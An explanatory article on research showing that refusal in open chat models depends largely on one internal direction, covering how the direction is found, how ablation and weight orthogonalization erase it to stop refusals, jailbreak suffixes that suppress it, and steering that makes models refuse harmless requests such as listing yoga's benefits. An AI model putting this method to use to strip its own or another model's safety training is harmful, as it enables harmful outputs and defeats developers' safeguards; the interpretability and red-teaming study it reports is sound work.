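# The finding that refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction (Arditi et al., 2024)

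## What was known about refusal inside language models before April 2024

A chat model refuses when it declines to carry out a request, usually because its developers trained it to treat the request as harmful. In April 2024, Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso, Aaquib Syed, Wes Gurnee and Neel Nanda published *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They found that refusal in open chat models depends on one direction in the numbers a model computes internally. Erasing that direction stopped most refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. In June, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported the result for 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights).

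The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by its internal parts and quantities. By the end of 2023, researchers had already published much of what it relied on, including directions that represent concepts, ways of steering a model with them, and a direction for harmful requests. Nobody had yet shown that removing a single quantity turns off refusal across multiple models.

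### How models learn to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues text but has no consistent tendency to help or decline. Fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training, turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Safety fine-tuning teaches it to refuse some instructions.

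Much of the early work on refusal used Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023. To train them to be safe, Meta had annotators write prompts likely to draw out unsafe answers, compare several responses from the model and choose the safest. Meta used those choices to train a second model to score responses, then used the scores to train the chat model. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards or penalises what the model writes but does not specify how the network should arrive at a refusal. Users soon found jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a fine-tuned model to comply anyway, so there was a practical as well as a scientific reason to study how models produce refusals internally.

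### The residual stream, and concepts as directions

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) call the vector at a given layer and token position an activation, and describe the residual stream as the model's running state for that token. The idea comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

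Layers add to the stream; they do not overwrite it. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, consists of several heads working side by side, each of which carries information from earlier tokens into the current one. The second, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token's vector on its own. In a simplified form of the notation that Arditi and colleagues use, the vector xᵢ of the token at position i changes within a layer as follows:

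hᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = hᵢ + MLP(hᵢ)

The attention term includes only positions up to i, so a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Because every step adds to the stream, a researcher can also add or subtract a vector, and later layers will process it like any component's contribution. After the last layer, the model converts the stream's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to choose the next token.

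A direction in this space is a vector r of length one. The dot product r · x measures how far the activation x lies along r. According to the linear representation hypothesis, meaningful concepts correspond to directions, so the dot product tracks how strongly a concept is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the idea to 2013 work by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues on the vectors that language models assign to words. In the best-known example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

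There are architectural reasons to expect this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that networks consist largely of linear maps with constants added, which can handle a direction with little distortion. Layers also repeatedly rescale their inputs to a standard size, which favours information that doesn't depend on length. According to the same paper, the strong claim that every feature is a clean and universal direction is almost certainly false for these models, but many interpretable features come close enough for the approximation to be useful. Nanda recalled in a later comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that even at the time he had thought it standard wisdom that most concepts are single directions.

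Researchers usually find a concept's direction with a difference of means, which is the average of the activations on prompts that show the concept minus the average on prompts that lack it. Adding this direction to the activations while the model runs is called activation addition, or steering. Models store many features in overlapping directions (superposition), and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from a limited set of prompts may pick up other features that happen to differ between the two sets. This caution applies to all the experiments below.

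### A direction for harm and a vector for refusal

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of harmfulness in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. They paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 harmless ones and took the difference in activations within each pair. They then extracted a direction from these differences using principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which data vary most. With this direction, they could classify new instructions as harmful or harmless with over 90% accuracy.

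Zou and colleagues then attached jailbreak text to the harmful instructions. Vicuna ordinarily refused 99% of them. A hand-written jailbreak cut the refusal rate to 65%, and a nonsense suffix found by automated search cut it to 16%. The direction still identified harmfulness with more than 90% accuracy throughout. Because the model was complying with requests that its activations still represented as harmful, Zou and colleagues concluded that something other than its perception of harm must explain its compliance. In 2024, Arditi also interpreted the direction as representing whether an instruction is harmful, separately from whether the model refuses it.

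Strengthening the direction increased refusals, but the model also carried out fewer harmless requests. Under the automated attack, plain addition raised the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 16% to 81%, and a conditional version, which boosts or suppresses the signal according to the model's activations, raised it to 83%. With no jailbreak present, the share of harmless requests the model carried out fell from 94% to 86% under plain addition and to 88% under the conditional version. That gap between the two methods is narrower than the paper's phrase "sharper tradeoff" suggests.

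Zou and colleagues did not report using the harmfulness direction to switch refusal off, but elsewhere in the same paper they switched it off with a direction for happiness. Adding that direction to the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model raised its compliance with harmful instructions from 0% to 100%. They treated this as a finding about emotion. The result shows that changing activations alone could undo safety training, but it gives little evidence about which internal quantity refusal depends on.

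Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, studied refusal itself with Gabrieli and colleagues in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They used multiple-choice questions with one refusing and one complying answer. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter filled in, subtracted one run's activations at that letter from the other's, and averaged the differences over all the questions. The two runs differ only in that letter, so most other influences should cancel out.

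The resulting vector changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers to 50 new multiple-choice questions. The model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. The vector had almost no effect on the 7-billion-parameter model's written answers. GPT-4 rated these for refusal on a ten-point scale, and the average was 4.62 without steering, 4.62 with the vector added and 4.60 with it subtracted. Panickssery and colleagues state that steering shifted all seven behaviours they tested. It did shift most of them, but these ratings show no meaningful shift for refusal. They could not solve this by steering more strongly, because that degraded the text.

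However, the model's activations on phrases such as "I cannot help" in its own replies did align with the vector, so a direction can detect a behaviour without controlling it. A vector measured at an answer letter may capture what refusing looks like in text but miss whatever triggers a refusal in conversation.

### The Llama 2 experiments of December 2023

Panickssery also mentored the next attempt, by Arditi and Obeso, in Berkeley's Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). On 8 December 2023 they posted *Refusal mechanisms*, a report of initial experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat. They were looking for a circuit, meaning the components and connections that lead from a harmful prompt to a refusal.

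They wrote 32 instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a", followed by an object. Sixteen objects were harmful, such as a gun, and sixteen were harmless, such as a pie or a teddy bear. Because the rest of the sentence was fixed, any difference in activations had to come from the object. They measured refusal by subtracting the logit for "Sure" from the logit for "Sorry" at the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins. This measure is crude because it compares only two possible first words, but it separated the two sets cleanly and gave one number per run.

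Their main tool was activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as replacing some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying in one activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

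Arditi and Obeso tested sufficiency by copying activations from harmful runs into harmless ones. They first patched the residual stream, one layer and token position at a time, and found three regions where this raised the refusal score. Two were expected, because patching early layers at the object's own token in effect replaces the pie with a weapon, and patching late layers at the final token replaces the finished output. The third was in early to middle layers at a bracket in the chat template, the fixed markup around a user's message. Although the bracket has nothing to do with harm, patching the stream there made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie, and its refusal was still about pies.

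Arditi and Obeso traced this signal to attention heads and identified the six that contributed most. Patching those six at the bracket produced only a partial refusal, in which the model offered to help with the pie but declined to give a recipe with illegal ingredients. When they doubled the heads' contribution, the model refused outright, and it also refused requests involving quilts, fishing rods and poems. The claim that six heads are enough to produce refusal therefore depends partly on doubling their contribution.

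Next they computed the difference between each head's mean output on harmful prompts and its mean output on harmless prompts. The six differences were similar, so they averaged them into one vector. Adding this vector to the stream at the bracket made the model refuse a request for a smoothie recipe, and subtracting it made the model agree to a harmful request. The post gives one example of each.

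A reader asked whether damping the heads would stop refusals, and Arditi replied that his team had tried it. On harmful prompts, they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from harmless prompts, and separately they ablated the heads, removing their contribution. The model still refused strongly in both cases. He concluded that other pathways must also trigger refusal, so the six heads were sufficient for it but not necessary.

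Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough. Some models have backup heads that are normally inactive and take over when others fail. In one measured case, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. These tests could not show whether Llama's remaining pathways were backups or had been active all along.

Removing the six heads had not stopped refusals, so a circuit described as a list of important heads might leave out much of what produces them. Subtracting the heads' averaged signal had worked, probably because subtraction acts directly on the residual stream and offsets the signal whichever component wrote it, while removing six heads leaves every other source in place. However, Arditi later reported that subtracting a refusal vector at particular layers did not consistently stop refusals while keeping the text coherent.

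From these results, Arditi and Obeso hypothesized that the model processes a request in three steps. Early layers form a representation of the task. Early to middle layers use it to compute a harmfulness feature. Middle to late layers then use both, and the model refuses if the harmfulness feature is active. Arditi and Obeso took the pie replies as evidence that the model represents task and harm separately, because the patch had changed one without changing the other.

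They acknowledged that their main experiments used one prompt format, although preliminary tests with other templates gave similar results and four of the heads appeared every time. They also acknowledged that they had tested only one kind of harm, dangerous objects, and no jailbreaks. The post does not mention that harm and refusal occurred together in all 32 prompts, so the experiments could not show which of the two the signal represented. Zou and colleagues had already found that harm and refusal do not always occur together.

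### From circuits to features

Arditi and Obeso had planned to fill in the circuit in finer detail, but the project moved to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), another research mentoring scheme, where Nanda and Gurnee supervised it in the winter of 2023–24. The team applied several patching methods to heads and neurons. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* reports that they found the rough outlines of a circuit but struggled to learn much about refusal from it. They then shifted their focus from the components that write to the residual stream to the features in it. Zou and colleagues had argued for much the same change.

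In a footnote, the team suggested that the failure may be due to how fine-tuning works. It seems to change a model's weights rather little, and to refine existing circuits or shift activations slightly towards certain regions more than it builds new mechanisms. If refusal comes from fine-tuning, there may be no dedicated refusal circuit to find. The team offered this explanation in hindsight, and it remains a conjecture. It is consistent with a result from Panickssery and colleagues, who had found that steering vectors computed from the Llama 2 base model also changed the chat model's behaviour. This suggests that fine-tuning had kept much of the earlier representation.

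The new hypothesis was that many different harmful prompts lead to one intermediate feature, which triggers refusal. This was far easier to test than a circuit, since researchers only had to erase or inject the feature and see how the model responded. Nanda later called it "a fallback idea" that Arditi had come up with using partial results from the search for the circuit.

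## How the refusal direction is found, added and erased

To test whether a single feature triggers refusal, Arditi and Obeso's team needed a candidate direction in each model and a way to add or remove it. Their method uses only averages, dot products and subtraction, with no further training. The team searched through many candidates and selected for the same effects that the experiments later measure, so they used separate prompts for the two stages.

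### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The harmful ones came from three published collections and covered far more than the dangerous objects used in the December 2023 experiments. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests such as rewriting a sentence in the negative. The team ran each model on every instruction and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the user's message. These tokens are the same for every prompt, and the model processes them after reading the whole request and just before replying.

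For a given layer and token position, let μ be the average activation on the harmful instructions and ν the average on the harmless ones. The difference of means is

r = μ − ν

The length of r is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length one in the same direction.

Each combination of layer and position yields its own candidate direction r, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi et al. compared them on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation instructions. To avoid generating full replies for every candidate, they measured only P, the probability that the reply begins with a token typical of refusals, such as the "I" in "I cannot". Their refusal metric is the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which is zero when P is 50% and negative when P is lower.

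They chose the candidate whose removal gave the lowest average metric on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions:

- Adding the vector had to bring the average metric on harmless instructions above zero, so that the chosen direction could cause refusal as well as prevent it.
- Removing it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions almost unchanged. The team required a KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, below 0.1.
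- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers. Close to the output, a direction may simply stand for a word like "I", and erasing it would block the usual wording of a refusal without affecting what leads to it.

In all 13 models, removing the chosen direction brought the average metric on harmful instructions below −4, a probability of less than 2%. The results of adding it varied much more. The average on harmless instructions was 7.7 for Llama-3 8B but only 0.1 for Llama-3 70B, a probability of about 53%, so the larger model's direction barely met the first condition.

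Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSMIC* that the metric would count a reply beginning "I can do that" as a refusal, but not one beginning "Here's why I cannot help." The metric also requires researchers to know in advance how a model phrases its refusals. They instead select a direction by comparing internal activations. After an intervention, harmful prompts should produce activations like those of harmless prompts, and vice versa.

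### Adding and erasing it

Activation addition shifts an activation x by the whole vector:

x′ = x + r

The team added r to the activations at every token position, but only at the layer from which r came. This moves the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones.

Directional ablation removes whatever part of x lies along the direction:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is the dot product of r̂ and x. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x along the direction, and subtracting this part from x leaves everything perpendicular to r̂ unchanged. Arditi et al. ablated the direction at every layer and token position, after both attention and the MLP. Otherwise a later component could write the direction back into the residual stream.

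An example with three numbers per activation shows how adding the direction differs from erasing it. Suppose the mean activation is (7, 1, 1) for harmful prompts and (4, −3, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is r = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the unit vector is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The harmless mean has a component of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0 along r̂, and the harmful mean has a component of 5. The table adds an activation from a third prompt, with a component of 10, twice that of the harmful mean.

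| Activation | Component along r̂ | After ablation | After subtracting r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean (7, 1, 1) | 5 | (4, −3, 1) | (4, −3, 1) |
| Harmless mean (4, −3, 1) | 0 | (4, −3, 1) | (1, −7, 1) |
| Extreme harmful prompt (10, 5, 2) | 10 | (4, −3, 2) | (7, 1, 2) |

Ablation and subtraction give the same result for the average harmful prompt, but not for the harmless mean. The harmless mean has no component along the direction, so ablation leaves it unchanged. Subtraction moves it to (1, −7, 1), where its component is −5 and where the model's activations would not normally be. Subtraction also removes a fixed amount, so the extreme prompt ends up as far along the direction as an average harmful prompt was before subtraction.

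In the models the team studied, most harmless prompts lay close to zero along the refusal direction, and harmful prompts lay well above it. Arditi gave this as one reason why ablation worked better than subtraction, and said it had led the team to try ablation.

Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting the refusal direction stopped refusals about as well as ablating it but did more damage to the model's handling of harmless text. They measured this damage with cross-entropy loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. On replies that each unmodified model had written to harmless instructions, ablation raised the loss by less than 0.07 in all 13 models, while subtraction raised it by at least 0.10. On the reference answers in the Alpaca dataset, however, four of the five Llama models had a slightly lower loss with subtraction than with ablation.

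Harmless prompts need not lie near zero in every model. If both means in the example were shifted by (6, 8, 0), r would stay the same, but the harmless mean would be (10, 5, 1), with a component of 10. Ablation would then drag it ten units away from its normal position. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, found a case of this kind in a model from the RWKV family, which uses a recurrent network in place of a transformer. Plain ablation made it produce nonsense. They corrected this by adding back the harmless mean's own component:

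x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀν

With this correction, the model wrote coherent text and stopped refusing. When the harmless mean has no component along the refusal direction, the added term is zero and the formula reduces to ordinary ablation. The success of plain ablation therefore depends partly on where a model's harmless activations lie.

### Making the erasure permanent

Weight orthogonalization has the same effect as directional ablation, but it changes the weights once instead of intervening every time the model runs. The residual stream is the sum of a token's embedding and everything the layers add to it, so it has no component along r̂ if none of these contributions has one. Arditi et al. therefore altered the weights that produce each contribution to remove its component along r̂ and leave the rest unchanged.

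The two methods are equivalent because projection is linear. Removing the component from each contribution before adding them up gives the same vector as removing it from the sum. Since the stream never contains the direction, each later layer receives the same input as it would under ablation, so the results for one method hold for the other.

### Tests on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested chat models from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). The developers of Gemma and Llama used preference-based training for safety, while those of Qwen and Yi used fine-tuning without it, so the sample included more than one way of teaching refusal.

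The main test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that covers ten kinds of harm, including fraud, malware and disinformation. The team gave each reply two scores. The refusal score depended on whether the reply contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and the safety score on whether Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, classified it as safe.

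Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the instructions. Ablation sharply reduced both the refusal score and the share of safe replies across the 13 models. The paper gives exact rates only for Llama-3 8B and shows the others in bar charts. For that model, the refusal score fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of safe replies from 97% to 15%. With 100 instructions, the standard error of each rate is at most five percentage points, far smaller than either change.

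The two scores differ because a reply can avoid refusing and still be harmless. Asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an altered Llama-3 70B offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round. A reply could also open with a stock refusal and then provide the harmful content, so counting refusal phrases alone would misjudge both kinds of reply.

To test the reverse, the team added r while the models responded to 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The models normally answered such requests, but with r added they refused many. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The paper again gives the rates only as a chart, but the validation results suggest that adding the direction had a less uniform effect than removing it.

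The tests support the paper's claim that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, at least on prompts like these. This is stronger evidence than the December experiments, in which the six attention heads were sufficient but not necessary. A separate check suggests that ablation does more than suppress familiar wording. An altered Llama-3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when the team asked it to, although it no longer used such sentences to refuse.

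### Side effects

An intervention could also stop refusals by damaging the model's general abilities. To check, the team compared the altered and original models on standard benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), ARC (school science), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model of each family.

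| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three benchmarks, no score in the table changed by more than 1.5 points, and some rose while others fell. Among the smaller models, Qwen 7B was the clearest exception, losing 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU. The team ran these benchmarks without the chat template, as a public leaderboard does, so the scores measure how much ability the model retained more directly than how well it would serve a user in conversation.

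TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by as much as 5.9 points in Yi 6B. Arditi and colleagues note that many of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the altered version suggested reasons for a cover-up. This change in how the model handles a false premise goes beyond refusal in the narrow sense. The direction may therefore also affect related behaviour, or it may contain unrelated material that the difference of means picked up.

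When asked which of several requests it would accept, the altered Llama-3 8B chose the same ones as the original model. It said it would refuse requests that ablation would be expected to make it answer, and its reasons made little sense. This was one example, but it suggests that removing refusal does not update what a model reports about its own behaviour.

### The exception: Llama 2 with its system prompt

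The largest exception appeared when the team compared weight orthogonalization with other jailbreaks on HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. They used 159 of its requests and its classifier, which judges whether a model has carried out a request. Under HarmBench's rules, each model is run with its default system prompt, text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. The team reported success rates with and without this prompt.

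| Altered model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's says only that it is a helpful assistant. The team first suspected that this difference explained the results. To test this, they gave Llama 2's prompt to the altered Qwen models, but the success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% for Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% for Qwen 14B. They then tried 12 system-prompt conditions on each 7-billion-parameter model. The average success rate was 30.0% for Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

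Arditi and colleagues suggest that ablation disables a model's trained refusal but leaves its ability to follow instructions intact. Llama 2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts, so it can still avoid harm when a prompt tells it to. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not trace the mechanism. The direction was necessary for most refusals when the model relied on its training, but Llama 2 could still withhold harmful content without it when explicitly instructed to.

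With default system prompts, orthogonalization worked about as well on Qwen 7B and 14B as an attack that searches for a separate adversarial suffix for each request. On Llama-2 7B it did worse, succeeding on 22.6% of requests compared with 34.5% for the suffix attack.

### From the April post to an existence proof

Several of these tests were new in the June paper, which Arditi and colleagues later published at NeurIPS 2024. The April post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, already contained ablation, weight orthogonalization and the JailbreakBench test. For the post, the team selected each direction only for its ability to stop refusals, and used the last token for most models. For the paper, they searched all the template positions systematically and added the conditions on inducing refusal, side effects and layer. They also added the capability benchmarks, the HarmBench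 comparison and a short analysis of how one adversarial suffix suppresses the direction.

To induce refusal, the post replaced each harmless activation's component along r̂ with the average harmful component, while the paper added r. In the worked example, both methods move the harmless mean to (7, 1, 1). Arditi reported that the choice made little difference because harmless prompts lie near zero along r̂.

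Arditi and colleagues describe their work as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to extract the direction. They say their method relies on several heuristics and is probably not optimal, that each of their measures of coherence has flaws, and that the result may not carry over to larger or proprietary models. An existence proof needs only one direction that works in each model, which doesn't have to be the cleanest or the only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) later found that different types of refusal have distinct but overlapping directions.

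How the direction is chosen matters, because the one that best separates two sets of prompts does not necessarily control the response best. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) chose the layer where refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones lay furthest apart along the direction, without testing which candidate best controlled behaviour. Ablating the chosen direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 68% to 20%, though the selection rule may not be why some refusals remained.

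Siu and colleagues ran the original procedure alongside their own on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. No single combination of selection method and intervention worked best for all eight. Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B readily stopped refusing harmful requests but were harder to make refuse harmless ones, much like Llama-3 70B in the original validation results. On Gemma-2 27B, the original procedure did not converge on a direction.

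## Whether refusal has only one direction, and what that direction represents

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal in each model they tested. Their experiments do not establish that this is the only direction that controls refusal or that it means "refuse", though their title can suggest both. They kept the best candidate in each model and did not look for others that might work independently of it. Changing a model's behaviour with a direction also does not reveal what the direction represents. They used the name "refusal direction" for convenience, and said the direction might represent harm, danger or something with no clear interpretation.

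### Other directions that control refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Arditi and colleagues had averaged activations to get candidate directions, then chosen among them by their effects. Wollschläger and colleagues searched directly for directions with those effects.

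Ablating the directions they found stopped refusals about as well as ablating the difference of means, but lowered TruthfulQA scores less. Across seven models, the average drop was 3.1 points with the new directions and 5.6 with the difference of means. Some of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on this benchmark therefore probably came from removing unrelated information in the difference of means, not from the loss of refusal itself.

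Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions. They took a few basis vectors at right angles to one another and considered every combination of them with non-negative weights. These combinations form a cone, which in two dimensions is a quarter of a plane. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal, which they checked by ablating 256 random directions from each cone. As the number of dimensions grew, ablating the weakest directions stopped fewer refusals, and this decline began at fewer dimensions in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions.

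A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because its perpendicular basis vectors could all act partly through the same central direction. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors of length one, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a five-dimensional cone, each basis vector has a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the line through the middle.

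Perpendicular directions can also affect each other through later layers. Suppose r and v are perpendicular vectors of length one. Ablating v leaves an activation's component along r unchanged at that point:

r · (x − v(v · x)) = r · x

But later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation, so they may write more or less along r than before. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either the difference of means or a refusal direction perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers.

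Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that were nearly independent, by this test, of the difference-of-means direction and of each other. Ablating any one of them stopped refusals much more often than ablating a random direction did, although each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last.

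In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these independent directions together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference of means. Combining differences of means from several layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one direction, because ablating several versions of the same direction should stop few more refusals than ablating one. Wollschläger and colleagues also found text that suppressed the first independent direction when added to a prompt, and this text jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

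They optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they had produced by intervening on the original difference of means. They acknowledge that sharing these targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Their results show that other directions can control refusal, but not how much a model relies on each of them when it refuses an ordinary request.

### Different kinds of refusal

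Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. A question may lack necessary information, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat the model as a person with a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six kinds concerned safety or content policy, two concerned the model's capabilities, and two concerned unclear requests. The last was over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request.

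They compared all 55 pairs of directions in Gemma. They describe cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, but only 18 pairs fall in that range, while 26 are above it and 11 below. The directions for hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice had similarities of 0.73 to 0.92 with one another. Those for over-refusal and incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling error is unlikely to explain these differences, since directions computed from different prompts of the same kind had an average similarity of at least 0.97.

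Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the models answered 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. With strong steering, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse more than 90% of the prompts in both sets. The main exception was in Qwen, which refused only 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of benign ones when steered with the direction for incomplete requests. Those rates are close to the 50% that the test set was built to produce without steering.

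Directions are hard to compare when the model refuses nearly everything. At a lower steering strength, Gemma still refused more than 90% of harmful prompts with every direction, but its refusals of benign prompts ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. Steering harder along the weaker directions gave a similar trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones, so Joad and colleagues compare all the directions to a single control knob.

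The directions did change the reasons the models gave for refusing. On harmful prompts, Gemma's refusals always cited its own limits, such as being a text-based AI, under the two capability directions, and always cited harm, law or ethics under several of the safety directions. The contrast was less clear in Llama, whose most common explanation under one capability direction was still safety.

To find out why such different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Within a layer, any two lists shared between 731 and 977 features, compared with about 61 expected by chance. This supports their conclusion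 that refusals share a common core, with further features for particular topics and styles. However, their count of roughly 880 features common to all 11 lists cannot be right, because some pairs share fewer than that.

When Joad and colleagues ablated one direction derived from safety prompts, Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts it had previously refused in two categories, prompts about its capabilities and prompts with missing information. In the other seven categories, it still refused at most 15%. Refusals unrelated to safety therefore seem to depend partly on something other than this direction.

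Joad and colleagues also ablated each category's direction and measured the effect on harmful prompts pooled from all 11 categories. Ablating any one of these directions stopped at most about 14% of Gemma's refusals, and they conclude that the directions transfer poorly between categories. But the appendix shows that ablating the hate-speech direction stopped fewer than 1% of refusals even among safety-related prompts. Ablating a direction computed from the general safety dataset stopped 1.8% of the pooled refusals, while ablating one computed from a different selection of prompts in that dataset stopped 76%. This gap suggests that the choice of prompts matters at least as much as the kind of refusal.

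The paper's main text also says that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. In the appendix, these figures are for directions computed from other selections of prompts, and Qwen's selection came from the safety dataset alone. Directions computed from three prompts per category stopped an average of only 35%, 38% and 46% of refusals, respectively. A shared direction can still stop many refusals, but the evidence that mixing categories produces a better one is weaker than the main text suggests.

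These experiments cover fairly small models. Wollschläger and colleagues tested Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of 70 billion parameters or more, whose richer circuitry might separate the directions further.

### Whether the direction represents harm or refusal

Jailbreaks can help distinguish harm from refusal, because they make a model comply with a request that is still harmful. Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful instructions. The suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions, while random text of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the instruction, but their attention shifted towards the suffix when it was present.

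Zou and colleagues had found that their harmfulness signal in Vicuna-13B persisted when the prompt included a suffix of this kind. The two results suggest that models represent harm and refusal separately, but the studies used different models and suffixes.

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu et al., 2024) extended the suffix analysis to four kinds of jailbreak and three models: Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. All four moved activations away from the refusal direction. When Yu and colleagues restored the component along the direction to its average for the original harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working. They interpret the direction as a signal of harmfulness, and jailbreaks as making a request look safe to the model. But restoring the component would also stop the attacks if the direction only triggered refusal, whether or not the model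 still recognised the harm.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the two interpretations within the same models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes at the end of the chat template's closing markup. They had noticed that models refuse harmful instructions much less often without this markup, which suggested that the decision to refuse may form at the markup tokens.

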